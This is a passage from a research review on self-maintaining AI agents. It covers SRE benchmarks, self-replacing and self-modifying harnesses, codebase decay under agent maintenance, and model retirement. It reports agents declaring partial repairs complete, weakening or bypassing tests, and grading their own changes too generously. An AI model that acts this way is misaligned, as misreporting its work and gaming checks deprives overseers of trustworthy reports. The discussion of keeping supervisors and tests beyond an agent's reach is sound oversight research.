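An agent that notices a fault must then find the cause. The best measurements of how well agents do this come from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Researchers deploy a working service, send it simulated traffic, break something, and let an agent investigate with logs, performance data and commands. These services consist of many programs working together, so they are harder to understand than a few thousand lines of Python. They are easier to repair in one way, because the agent runs outside the service and the fault never affects the agent.

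*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on 90 problems of this kind. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall. It diagnosed 72.6% correctly, repaired 75.6%, and did both in 60.7% of runs. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashed and recovered by itself, Claude Code's correct diagnoses fell to 62.6%, while its repairs stayed about the same, at 76.3%. All the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found.

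When the agent misdiagnosed a fault, its repair still worked in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the conditions. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy without knowing the cause. At other times it saw that the failure persisted and tried another explanation. The procurement agent could also repair faults it has misdiagnosed, as long as it can observe their effects.

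Faults below the application were much harder. Clark and colleagues made disk reads on one machine occasionally return errors. In every run, Claude Code and Stratus, an agent built for this work, blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk's diagnostics. An agent that stays on one rented server for years may well encounter this fault.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and also checked whether repairs lasted. Its 20 tasks involved an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service. After the agent stopped, the test software measured the service under traffic for three minutes. It then restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent had changed only what the task allowed. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of its runs. Averaged over all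 reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed 31%. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, moving from the lowest setting to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the average cost more than doubled.

In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, yet 41% of those runs failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog was still draining or damaged records remained. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule, often by continuing to adjust a setting it had already corrected. Across all runs, 782 repairs worked when the agent declared them complete but failed after a restart or when the fault was next triggered. In 549 of the 595 runs where the agent carried out only part of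 a repair, it declared the work complete.

The procurement agent has days to watch a repair instead of an hour, which should keep it from declaring some repairs successful too early, provided that something prompts it to check them again. Repairs that are lost on restart are a bigger danger for it, because they may appear to work for months until the hosting company reboots the server.

Both benchmarks give the agent a failure to fix, so neither measures whether it would notice one. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Its agent wakes every two minutes, reads the accumulated alerts and isn't told when a fault begins. About 60 faults occur within an hour. The best of ten methods linked 77.5% of them to the right alerts and named the exact cause of 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%. No method repaired more than 2.4%.

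That repair rate is weak evidence about the procurement agent because about six faults were active at a time, each disappeared after four to twelve minutes, and the models were the fairly cheap Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In shorter runs with only five faults, one of the agents handled 16.7% from start to finish, compared with none in the full runs. The detection result is more useful. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second overall, with 33.5 points out of 100 against 41.3 for the winner. All ten methods also relied on alerts that ordinary code raised using 44 rules the researchers had written, and the agents had to interpret those alerts.

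### How a program can replace its own code

Most edits to a running program take effect only after a restart, because the old code is already in memory. A process that has stopped cannot restart itself, so another program must be running to start the new version.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, built such an arrangement for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent with a large harness. The agent runs in a container, an isolated package that holds a program and its dependencies. A supervisor runs permanently outside the container. Replacement goes as follows:

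1. A scheduled job scans recent conversations and collects tasks that the agent handled badly.
2. A coding agent finds the cause, plans a change and edits the source code, while the live version keeps running. Separate calls to the coding agent review the plan and the code.
3. The supervisor builds a new container image from the edited code.
4. Temporary containers run the failed tasks again on the new version, without access to the live agent's data.
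5. If the results are good enough and the user agrees, the supervisor stops the old container and starts the new one with the same stored data.
6. For up to 90 seconds, the supervisor checks every five seconds that the new version is running and responding. Three successful checks in a row make the change permanent.
7. Otherwise the supervisor restores the last version that it has recorded as good.

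An abandoned agent would have to skip the user's agreement in step 5. The other steps can run without a person, and each catches different failures.

| Part | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review and build | Obvious mistakes and code that does not build | Faults that appear only when the program runs |
| Trial on a copy | Crashes and bad results on the tasks tried | Faults on other tasks or with live data |
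| Health check | A new version that fails to start or soon stops responding | Wrong output and faults that appear later |
| Rollback | Bad code that another part has detected | Damage to stored data and changes in outside services |
| Supervisor | A crash of the agent | Faults in the supervisor |

The procurement agent works once a day, so a 90-second check at noon would show only that the program had started. A better check would make the new version do a whole morning's work, without publishing the result, before the supervisor accepted that version.

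Rollback can also leave bad data behind. In MOSS, stored data passes unchanged from the old version to the new one and back again after a rollback, so the old version inherits any bad records the new one has written. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that rollback has to remove a component's effects as well as the component. It describes DeepSeek Harness, which can unload one plugin, undo its registrations and other effects, and load revised code while the rest of the agent keeps running. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) sets out the theory behind this design. Its main objection to restarts is that each one discards whatever the program held in memory and interrupts work in progress. The procurement agent is idle for most of the day and can restart with little disruption, so it would benefit more from copying its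 data before every change.

The supervisor is the weak point. If it crashes while the agent is running, the agent keeps running but can no longer replace itself or roll back. If it crashes after stopping the old version and before starting the new one, neither version runs. The operating system can restart a crashed supervisor but cannot correct a bad edit to its code. Shi and colleagues warn that a faulty self-modification can disable the process needed for recovery. The obvious protection is to deny the agent permission to edit the supervisor.

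An agent cannot repair a supervisor that it cannot edit. The MOSS supervisor relies on Docker, which builds and runs the containers, and on an outside coding agent, and a change to either could break it. The short script that restores the last working copy after several failed starts could be enough for the procurement agent, and it needs little beyond the operating system.

### Why a planted division by zero is an easy fault

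In the recorded Wactorz demonstration, an agent repaired a deliberate division by zero and kept its count. The division raised an exception every time, and Python's error report shows the failing line, which in this case was also the cause. The program was short, and a model had just written it. Almost any edit that removed the division would have ended the error. The count survived because the program had saved it separately from the code.

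If the agent had counted every person twice, no exception would have occurred, so Wactorz would have had nothing to send for repair. The renamed field in the procurement service is also harder to handle, because an error may appear far from its cause, in the code that formats the summary, or not at all.

The demonstration also did not change the runtime. Kasnesis and colleagues describe Wactorz as a single Python process that contains both the supervisor and the agents. The supervisor can therefore restart an agent whose code raises an exception, but a fault that kills the process also kills the supervisor. The model rewrote one agent's code while the code that called the model still worked. The procurement agent has only one harness, so a fault could stop both the agent's code and the code that calls the model.

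### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some researchers have let agents edit the harness they run on, to improve it rather than to repair it. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change helps. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change on coding tasks instead.

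The Darwin Gödel Machine began with one simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. After 80 steps, the score on a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

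The underlying model was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout the SWE-bench run, so the gain came from the harness. For example, the agents had given themselves an editing tool that replaced a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best. The improved harness also worked with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the improved one 59.5%.

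This shows that agents can usefully edit their own harness, but they did so under protections that a lone agent lacks. Every new version first had to attempt ten tasks. The system discarded any version that did not compile or could no longer edit code, and nothing was lost because its parent was still in the archive. The agents could not change the archive or the selection procedure. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the latest version that could still edit code. Progress was worse, because one poor change made later improvements harder. An agent that repairs itself in place resembles this weaker arrangement, although it can keep old copies. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

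Other systems have since scored higher, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects several of their results. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, from the same year as the Darwin Gödel Machine, went from 17% to 53% on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks. On a set of 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 78.3%. The models and tasks differ, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from better self-modification. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did change how the agent learns from failure. Earlier systems usually based an edit on one failed attempt, but theirs can draw on several tasks at once, or on how an agent from another line of descent approached the same task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task.

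These scores come from fixed sets of tasks. A self-maintaining agent has to edit its harness when something outside it changes, often with no score to show whether the edit helped.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

An agent that writes both a repair and its tests can approve a bad change, because a misunderstanding in the repair is likely to reappear in the tests. MOSS chooses what to look for in each task, rates the results and decides when it has fixed the problem. In one case, it judged its own work too generously. Cai and colleagues gave it four auditing tasks and had a separate grader score the agent before and after the change. MOSS accepted its first change, which raised the grader's average score from 0.25 to 0.61, still below the pass mark of 0.75. One task averaged 0.90, and the other three averaged between 0.46 and 0.55.

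Similarly, agents in Incident-Arena nearly always declared their partial repairs complete, and in some DEPBENCH runs agents weakened or bypassed tests. The usual answer is to put the tests beyond the agent's reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this with its benchmark, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends trying every harness change in isolation against a fixed set of regression tests, and having a person approve changes to credentials, network access and deployment. An abandoned agent has nobody to give that approval, but it will eventually have to make such changes, for example to get a new key or move to another server.

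A fixed set of tests can go out of date. When `closing_date` becomes `deadline`, any test that expects the old name will reject a correct repair, so the agent needs permission to change that test. The operator could let the agent edit tests of the incoming data's format but not tests of the finished summary. The summary tests could check that most notices have a closing date, that this date falls after the publication date, and that each link leads to a page that mentions bridge repair. The agent should also be barred from editing arithmetic checks like those of Dip and colleagues, since they compare the service's answers with one another and do not depend on the agent's opinion of its own work.

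A repair that deleted the closing date would fail these tests, but one that took the date from the wrong field, such as the planned start of construction, would pass them all.

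## What happens to a codebase that agents maintain for months?

Suppose that after that last repair, the procurement agent's summaries give the planned start of construction as the closing date. Months later, the service changes its date format, and the agent has to edit the same code again. It reads its earlier version, sees that all the tests pass, and carries the mistake over. If it also saves some current output as a new test, every later repair will have to reproduce the mistake to pass.

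Benchmarks of single upgrade repairs can't show what happens over months of maintenance, because each task starts with working code that people wrote. An agent that maintains itself starts each repair with the code that the previous repair left. Even if every repair had the same chance of success, failures would add up over the years. The chance may also fall over time, because a patch that works today can make the next change harder. For example, if the agent writes a new field name into six places instead of one, its tests pass, but it will have to find all six the next time the name changes.

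### Replaying the history of real projects

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with a series of changes by replaying the histories of Python projects. Each of the 100 tasks uses two versions of a project, on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) apart. The agent receives the earlier version and must make it pass the tests that people wrote for the later one.

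It has up to 20 rounds to do this. In each round, an architect agent reads the tests that still fail and writes at most five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, edits the code to meet them. Ordinary software then runs the tests, and the next round starts from the edited code, even if the edits made it worse.

The main measure, EvoScore, first turns the test results after each round into a value *a* between −1 and 1. Let *n* be the number of tests that pass after the round, *n₀* the number that passed at the start, and *n\** the number that pass in the later human version.

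- If *n* is at least *n₀*, then *a* = (*n* − *n₀*) / (*n\** − *n₀*). This reaches 1 when the agent has closed the whole gap.
- If *n* is below *n₀*, then *a* = (*n* − *n₀*) / *n₀*. This reaches −1 when no test passes any more.

EvoScore is a weighted average of these values over N rounds:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

With γ = 1, every round counts equally. A larger γ gives more weight to later rounds, when the consequences of early decisions appear. Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and 120 in the later version, and two agents each work for three rounds.

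| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 110 pass, a = 0.50 | 115 pass, a = 0.75 | 90 pass, a = −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Agent B | 102 pass, a = 0.10 | 107 pass, a = 0.35 | 114 pass, a = 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Agent A is faster at first but later breaks things. It ties with the slower agent B when the weights are equal and falls well behind when γ = 2.

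The formula penalizes broken tests only lightly. Gaining ten tests from the start adds 0.5 to *a*, while losing ten from the start subtracts only 0.1, although most users would mind the loss more. An agent that fixes ten tests and breaks five gets the same value as one that fixes five and breaks none. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted the tasks in which an agent caused no regression in any round.

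Most of the 20 models tested managed this in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, managed it in more than half. Most models also finished over half of the tasks with requirements unmet. But newer models always had a higher EvoScore than older ones from the same company, and the gains were much larger for models released in 2026. Current models would probably do better.

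The set-up also made regressions more likely, because the programmer was not allowed to run any tests. An ordinary coding agent runs tests after an edit and can undo much of the damage before it finishes. But the agents had an advantage over the procurement agent, because after every round the architect received a list of failing tests, including any that the last round had broken. People had written those tests for a later version of the program than the one the agents were working on.

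The evidence that agents did worse in later rounds is weak. Regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models as the rounds went on, but for 11 of the 20 each regression affected a smaller share of the tests. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agents met the easy requirements first and then resorted to trial and error on the hard ones. That would produce more regressions late in a task even if the code had become no harder to change.

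Chen and colleagues did find differences between the agents' code and the human developers' code. On the tasks that agents solved, 15 of the 20 models followed surface conventions, such as line length and naming, better than the developers had, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index, which falls as code gains more branches. The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers did, and the researchers think the agents skipped the extra work that keeps a program easy to modify.

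Every SWE-CI task comes from a stretch of history in which the project's dependencies stayed the same. The benchmark therefore tests how accumulated changes affect a program, and an agent that does well on it could still fail when an outside service breaks.

### New features kept arriving while old ones broke

A low score on a long series of tasks might only mean that the tasks are hard. To check this, *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), originally called *EvoClaw*, gives agents the same tasks in two ways. It divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a piece of work with one purpose. In the isolated version, every milestone starts from the code the human developers had at that point. In the continuous version, the agent builds each milestone on its own earlier work.

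An average milestone has 17 tests that fail beforehand and should pass afterwards, and 6,218 that already pass and should keep passing. Recall is the share of the first group that the agent fixes. Precision is (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1), where "fixed" counts the tests the agent fixes in the first group and "broken" counts the tests in the second group that now fail. The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either one is low.

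Agents scored above 80% on isolated milestones and at most 38.03% on continuous ones. The drop was steepest on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The table gives the continuous results for some of the 15 combinations of model and harness.

| Model and harness | Recall | Precision | Score | Milestones with every test passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
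| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 55.2% | 37.3% | 38.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 56.3% | 37.8% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 49.7% | 27.8% | 28.9% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 40.8% | 28.0% | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 32.7% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 13.4% |

Deng and colleagues then added up recall and precision over each run. Recall kept growing at a nearly steady rate as the agents continued to deliver new features. Precision soon levelled off for every model because regressions piled up faster than the agents fixed them. Most of the milestones that agents fully completed were early ones that depended on little else.

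The study traced how failures spread in the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code by following each broken test until it passed again or the run ended. As the runs went on, more of the failures were inherited from earlier milestones, and more tests could not run at all. About 57% of the tracked failures came from faulty logic in an edit made in the right place. The rest came from a missing part or an unnecessary change that broke something.

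The comparison between isolated and continuous work is the strongest evidence that agents' earlier mistakes hurt their later work. But a program can still mostly work when precision is as low as 38%. An agent that made all 17 new tests pass and broke 28 of the 6,218 old ones would have a precision of 39%, with more than 99% of the old tests still passing. A user might notice nothing for weeks, unless one of the 28 broken tests checks something basic, such as whether the program starts.

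The best-performing agents read a lot of code before editing and ran tests regularly. The worst-performing agents kept editing the same files without testing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro tested more than most and still scored low, so testing alone was not enough. These are correlations among a few models, but they fit what one would expect from human programmers.

The replayed history covers many months, but Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code took under three hours per project on average. The benchmark therefore measures the effect of many changes made in quick succession. The procurement agent would make its changes over years and could observe each one in use before making the next.

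### Disorder in agent-written code

All twelve models in SWE-Milestone have since been superseded, but much newer models have been tested on a third benchmark of this kind, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026). An agent writes a small program from a specification, then extends it several times as new requirements arrive. The benchmark has 36 programs with a total of 196 stages, or checkpoints. The agent decides how to structure the code and gets examples but no test suite.

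None of the 15 agents in the original study completed any program from start to finish. The best one passed 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). By late November 2026, Snorkel AI's public *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard listed several newer models, and the best result had risen to 32 checkpoints (16.3%).

| Model and reasoning effort | Passes this checkpoint and all earlier ones | Passes this checkpoint's own tests | Passes its core tests | Erosion |
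| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.4% | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.494 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, highest | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.495 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.559 |

The first column of percentages is weak evidence of decay, because an agent that overlooks an unusual case at the first checkpoint and never fixes it fails every later checkpoint of that program, even if its code gets no worse. Newer agents pass the core tests at about 70% of checkpoints, so their programs usually do their main job and fail on details. That might be good enough for the procurement agent, depending on which details fail.

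The measures of code quality are more relevant here. Orlanski and colleagues found agent-written code twice as eroded as the code of 473 open-source Python projects, and 2.3 times as verbose. The human projects also got worse less often over their histories, and by less. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions, which are those with more than 10 possible paths. A function's complexity is its number of possible paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. If a program has one 100-line function with 16 paths and five 25-line functions with 4 paths each, the long function has a complexity of 160 and the others 20 each, so the program's erosion is 160/260, or 0.62.

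It is less clear whether this disorder makes agents fail. Among the runs Snorkel AI lists, one with GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion, 0.789, but also the second-highest share of checkpoints passed together with all earlier ones, 15.3%. The run with the lowest erosion, 0.280, used GPT-5.4 and passed only 9.2%. The models differ in ability, which could hide an effect of disorder. But untidy code does not seem to be what stopped these agents over the five or six checkpoints of an average program. It is unknown whether it would stop them after fifty changes. *SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also has agents build on their own code, from one release of a software package to the next.

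### Keeping the project and replacing the agents

Some researchers have tried to stop the build-up by reorganising the work. A long-running agent gradually fills its context, the text the model can take into account at once, and loses track of earlier decisions. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EvoX Genesis, which deals with this by using each agent for one job and then discarding it. The system keeps everything later agents need in the project itself.

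A new agent receives the last accepted version of the project and one directory to work in. Short files in that directory and its parent directories describe what the code must do. The agent can hand parts of its job to other agents, each with a smaller directory. Each agent edits a separate copy of the project, and the agent that assigned the job checks the tests and accepts or rejects the change. A rejected change leaves the project as it was. When an agent finishes, its conversation disappears, and the next agent has only the information saved in the project.

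In the largest trial, Genesis wrote a C compiler. Starting without any compiler code, it produced about 220,000 lines of Rust in 123 hours. The work took 1,019 agent jobs with the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash and cost $44 in model usage. More than nine in ten of these jobs contributed changes that remained in the final version.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether repairs lasted. They ran the compiler on the same 100 randomly generated programs at three points in its development. At first 61 passed, after a series of repairs 93 passed, and after a later revision the same 93 still passed. The other seven timed out, as they did under an established compiler. This is the opposite of the pattern in SWE-Milestone, but the check covers only one later revision, and a single run isn't enough to tell how often repairs would last this well.

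Regressions did occur in another trial, in which Genesis wrote software that draws three-dimensional graphics for web browsers. Between two versions, 39 pages of one official test suite went from failing to passing, and five went from passing to failing. The agents found and repaired these faults because they later ran the same suite again, and the final version passed 2,017 of 2,019 pages across two suites. Yet when Huang and colleagues compared the pictures it drew with reference pictures, only 16 of 38 scenes made with a popular graphics library met the standard, so the tests had missed many faults that a user would see.

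In a third trial, DeepSeek V4 Flash took over a compiler that a different model, GLM 5.2, had written, and continued the work from the project files alone. It finished by passing all 1,820 programs in its main test collection, which had held 1,870 when it took over. Some changes to the testing were needed, because 190 of 275 early failures came from a mistake in how the test software compared outputs. But the agents also dropped 50 programs, each for a documented reason such as an unsupported feature. Some of these exclusions are surely right, but the perfect result still applies to a set of tests that changed while the agents were working towards it.

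### Small steps and a separate tester

*Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead runs an existing coding agent in repeated loops, with the same model filling three roles in each. A planner reads the specification and the last test report, then chooses one small addition along with any urgent repairs. A developer writes the code and tests it while working, but its own statement that the job is done does not count. A tester then examines a read-only snapshot of the code and reports what works, what fails and what it could not confirm.

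With GPT-5.5 in Codex, three loops raised the average score on 45 game-building tasks from 49.6 to 71.5 out of 100. An agent that only received two more prompts to continue reached 58.2, so most of the gain came from the loop structure rather than the extra work. On 15 difficult programming tasks, results improved through the ninth loop and fell slightly in the tenth.

In one variation, Yan and colleagues had the agent rebuild the whole game from scratch in every loop instead of patching it, using what it had learned from the previous test report. This avoids inheriting faults from old code. After three loops, rebuilding scored 63.7, lower than continued patching, and used about a third more text. But three loops are too few for much damage to build up, and these were complete games. For a harness of a few thousand lines, a fresh rewrite every few years might take little enough work to be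 worth trying, as long as the old version stays available.

The longest trial ran for several days and 70 loops. GPT-5.6 Sol started with a requirements document and an empty folder and built a first-person shooter in which the player has to defuse a bomb. The tester recorded 81 faults or missing features. The number still open grew during the first 27 loops, while the agents were adding the basic parts, and began to fall near the end. By loop 70 the agents had closed 65 of the 81.

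Seventeen of the closed issues had to be reopened because a later change broke the same behaviour again. Regressions were therefore common even with a separate tester, but the tester caught these and the planner could schedule repairs. The count excludes any faults the tester missed, and nobody seems to have scored the finished game independently. People intervened during the run only to restore the network or the model connection when either failed, but an abandoned agent would have nobody to do even that.

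### Maintenance without a finished test suite

These two projects partly answer the benchmarks. They show that agents can make hundreds of changes to one program without ruining it, if something keeps a good version, limits each change and reruns the old tests. The agents in SWE-Milestone worked under looser rules. But Genesis and Harness-of-Harness mostly built new software to a fixed specification, which is easier than maintenance in one important way.

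When the target is fixed, the agents always know what counts as finished. A compiler either translates a C program correctly or does not, and it can be compared with other compilers. Genesis also rewrote part of MESA, a program that models how stars evolve, and could compare the results with those of the original. People supplied all of these standards before the work began. They also set the milestones and started each new phase. The tests stayed valid throughout, apart from faults in the tests themselves.

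The information the procurement agent should report can change. If the service starts publishing two closing dates, one for questions and one for bids, neither earlier versions of the program nor the old test suite can show which one the summary should give. A short written specification might help. If the operator had left a note defining the closing date as the last day for submitting a bid, a separate tester could read a few notices and find the error. With that note, the tester would also have caught the repair that used the start of construction. The tester would be the same model as the developer, so it might misread the notice in the same way, but it would at least be looking at the notice rather than the code.

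Other changes need a decision that no note anticipates. For example, the service might stop covering bridges and refer readers to a regional site. Companies with the best models still leave many of these decisions to people. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The figure does not separate changes that agents could not make alone from those where a person only chose what to build. DeepMind's software is also far larger than the procurement agent and changes much faster.

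The procurement agent has a large advantage over all of these projects because it needs little maintenance. The human solution to an average SWE-Milestone task changes 570 lines, and each project has an average of 14 tasks, so one run involves changing about 8,000 lines, more than the agent's whole harness. An agent that only responds to forced changes might edit a few dozen lines a year, and would take more than a century to change that many. The collapse in precision on the benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of what would happen to the procurement agent.

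The agent can also keep its repairs from building on one another. When the service renames `closing_date` to `deadline`, the agent could add a small piece of code that changes the new name back to the old one as the data arrives. The rest of the program then stays as the operator left it. If the repair proves wrong, the agent can replace it without touching anything else. This works for renamed fields and changed formats, which are probably the most common cases. It would not help an agent that also tries to improve itself, because each improvement changes the code that later repairs must work with.

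## Can an agent replace its model when the provider retires it?

An adapter can hide a renamed field from the rest of the program, but it can't bring back a model the provider has switched off. The procurement agent has to move to a different model before the old one is retired, or have a replacement ready when that happens.

### How retirement works

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* classifies every model as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. Active models have full support, while legacy models get no more updates. Deprecated models still work but have a retirement date and a recommended replacement. After that date, every request to the model fails with a 404 ("not found") error. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, on the page and by email to customers who use it. Using a model name without a date does not avoid retirement, since `claude-opus-4-5` retires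 together with `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. It may retire models sooner if safety or compliance requires it. It broke the six-month promise for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which got three months' notice.

When Google retires a model, it sometimes shuts the model down and sometimes redirects requests to a newer one. It shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026. Since 1 December 2026, it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, at that model's price, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

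The start dates below for Anthropic and OpenAI models come from the model names. The rest come from Google's release notes and *Gemini deprecations*.

| Model | Available from | Withdrawn | Time in service | Notice | A call to the old name then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 61 days | Fails |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 61 days | Fails |
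| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 6 months | Fails |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months | 3 months | Fails |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 months | 103 days | Fails |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 months | 29 days | Goes to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks | Same day | Goes to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

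Models typically stay in service for 12 to 17 months. An agent that moved to a newly released model each time would change models about four times in five years, and one that moved to an older model would change more often. For example, Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Opus 4.1 but guarantees its availability only until 28 May 2027, less than ten months after Opus 4.1 retired.

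Providers set their own notice periods and sometimes make exceptions. Willison's *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* reports that in March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice before ending an earlier model, also called Codex. That model had been a free beta for over a year, so a paying customer would probably get more notice today.

### The same retirement with and without warning

Suppose the procurement agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic announces that the model will retire on 30 November and recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5. The email goes to the absent operator, but the harness also runs a short weekly script that looks up the model's name in Anthropic's table. The script finds the word "Deprecated" and gives the agent the task of moving to the replacement before the date shown.

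The agent copies its harness and changes the model name in the settings. The first test call fails because the operator had set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero, and newer Claude models accept only the default. Sonnet 4.5 is still working, so it reads the error message, checks the documentation and deletes the setting. For several weeks the agent runs both models on each morning's notices and compares the summaries. In mid-November it switches to Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic will serve until at least 28 September 2027.

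Without the weekly script, the agent works normally until 30 November, when the harness fetches the notices, sends them to the model and gets a 404 error. It retries, then the watchdog restarts it, but the error recurs. If the harness repairs errors as Wactorz does, it sends the error report to a language model, but the only one it is configured to use is the retired one. The account still has money, and the same key works for about a dozen other Claude models. Fixing the problem only requires changing the model name and deleting one setting, but no software still running can work that out.

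Model retirements catch people unprepared too. In *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, a post on Google's developer forum, Rinkesh reported 404 errors on a paid key and asked which model to use instead. The automation service Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that existing workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless someone edited them.

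Ordinary code can help if someone writes it in advance. OpenAI's *Models* describes a list of models, available to any customer's program, with an optional `shutdown_date` for each. A script can check that date and raise an alert months ahead. Choosing a replacement from the list is riskier, because it gives each model's name, owner and creation date but not its purpose. A script that took the newest entry could pick an image generator. In early November 2026 it could have picked GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that needs a separate set-up before the first request, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

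Anthropic's table would be more useful in an emergency because it lists a replacement for every retired model and Anthropic keeps the replacements current. Claude 1.0 retired in November 2024, and its listed replacement is now Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out about a year later. A script that copied the replacement's name from the table could get an agent working again after years, if the page's layout hadn't changed and the new model accepted the old settings. In the example, the script would have failed because the new model didn't accept the old temperature setting.

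### Fallback lists and routing services

The usual protection is a list of other models to try. OpenClaw, an assistant agent, follows fixed rules for this, described in its *Model failover* documentation. When a call fails, OpenClaw may retry the same model for a while, then tries any other stored credentials for the same provider, and then moves to the next model on the operator's list. It switches models when the model is missing, the key is invalid, the account is empty or the server is overloaded. It does not switch when the model refuses the task, and when the text is too long for the model, it first tries to shorten the text.

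OpenClaw uses the fallback list only where the operator has allowed it. If a user has picked a model by hand and it fails, OpenClaw reports the failure and doesn't try another model. The same applies to an agent with its own model setting, unless that setting includes a fallback list. A scheduled job, as the procurement agent would be, uses the general list unless the operator has given the job its own. If the job's own list is empty, the job has no fallback.

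OpenClaw uses the fallback model for the current turn only. If the first model were retired, the procurement agent would therefore call it every morning, get a 404 error and switch to the second. This could continue for as long as the second model remained available. But the second model can also read the log, see that the first no longer exists and edit the settings, so the agent can repair itself again once any model on the list responds.

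A routing service does the same job outside the agent's server. OpenRouter gives access to models from many companies through one account. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, a request can include an ordered list of models, any error can trigger a switch to the next one, and the customer pays the price of the model that responds. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes similar software that switches models after a set number of failed retries.

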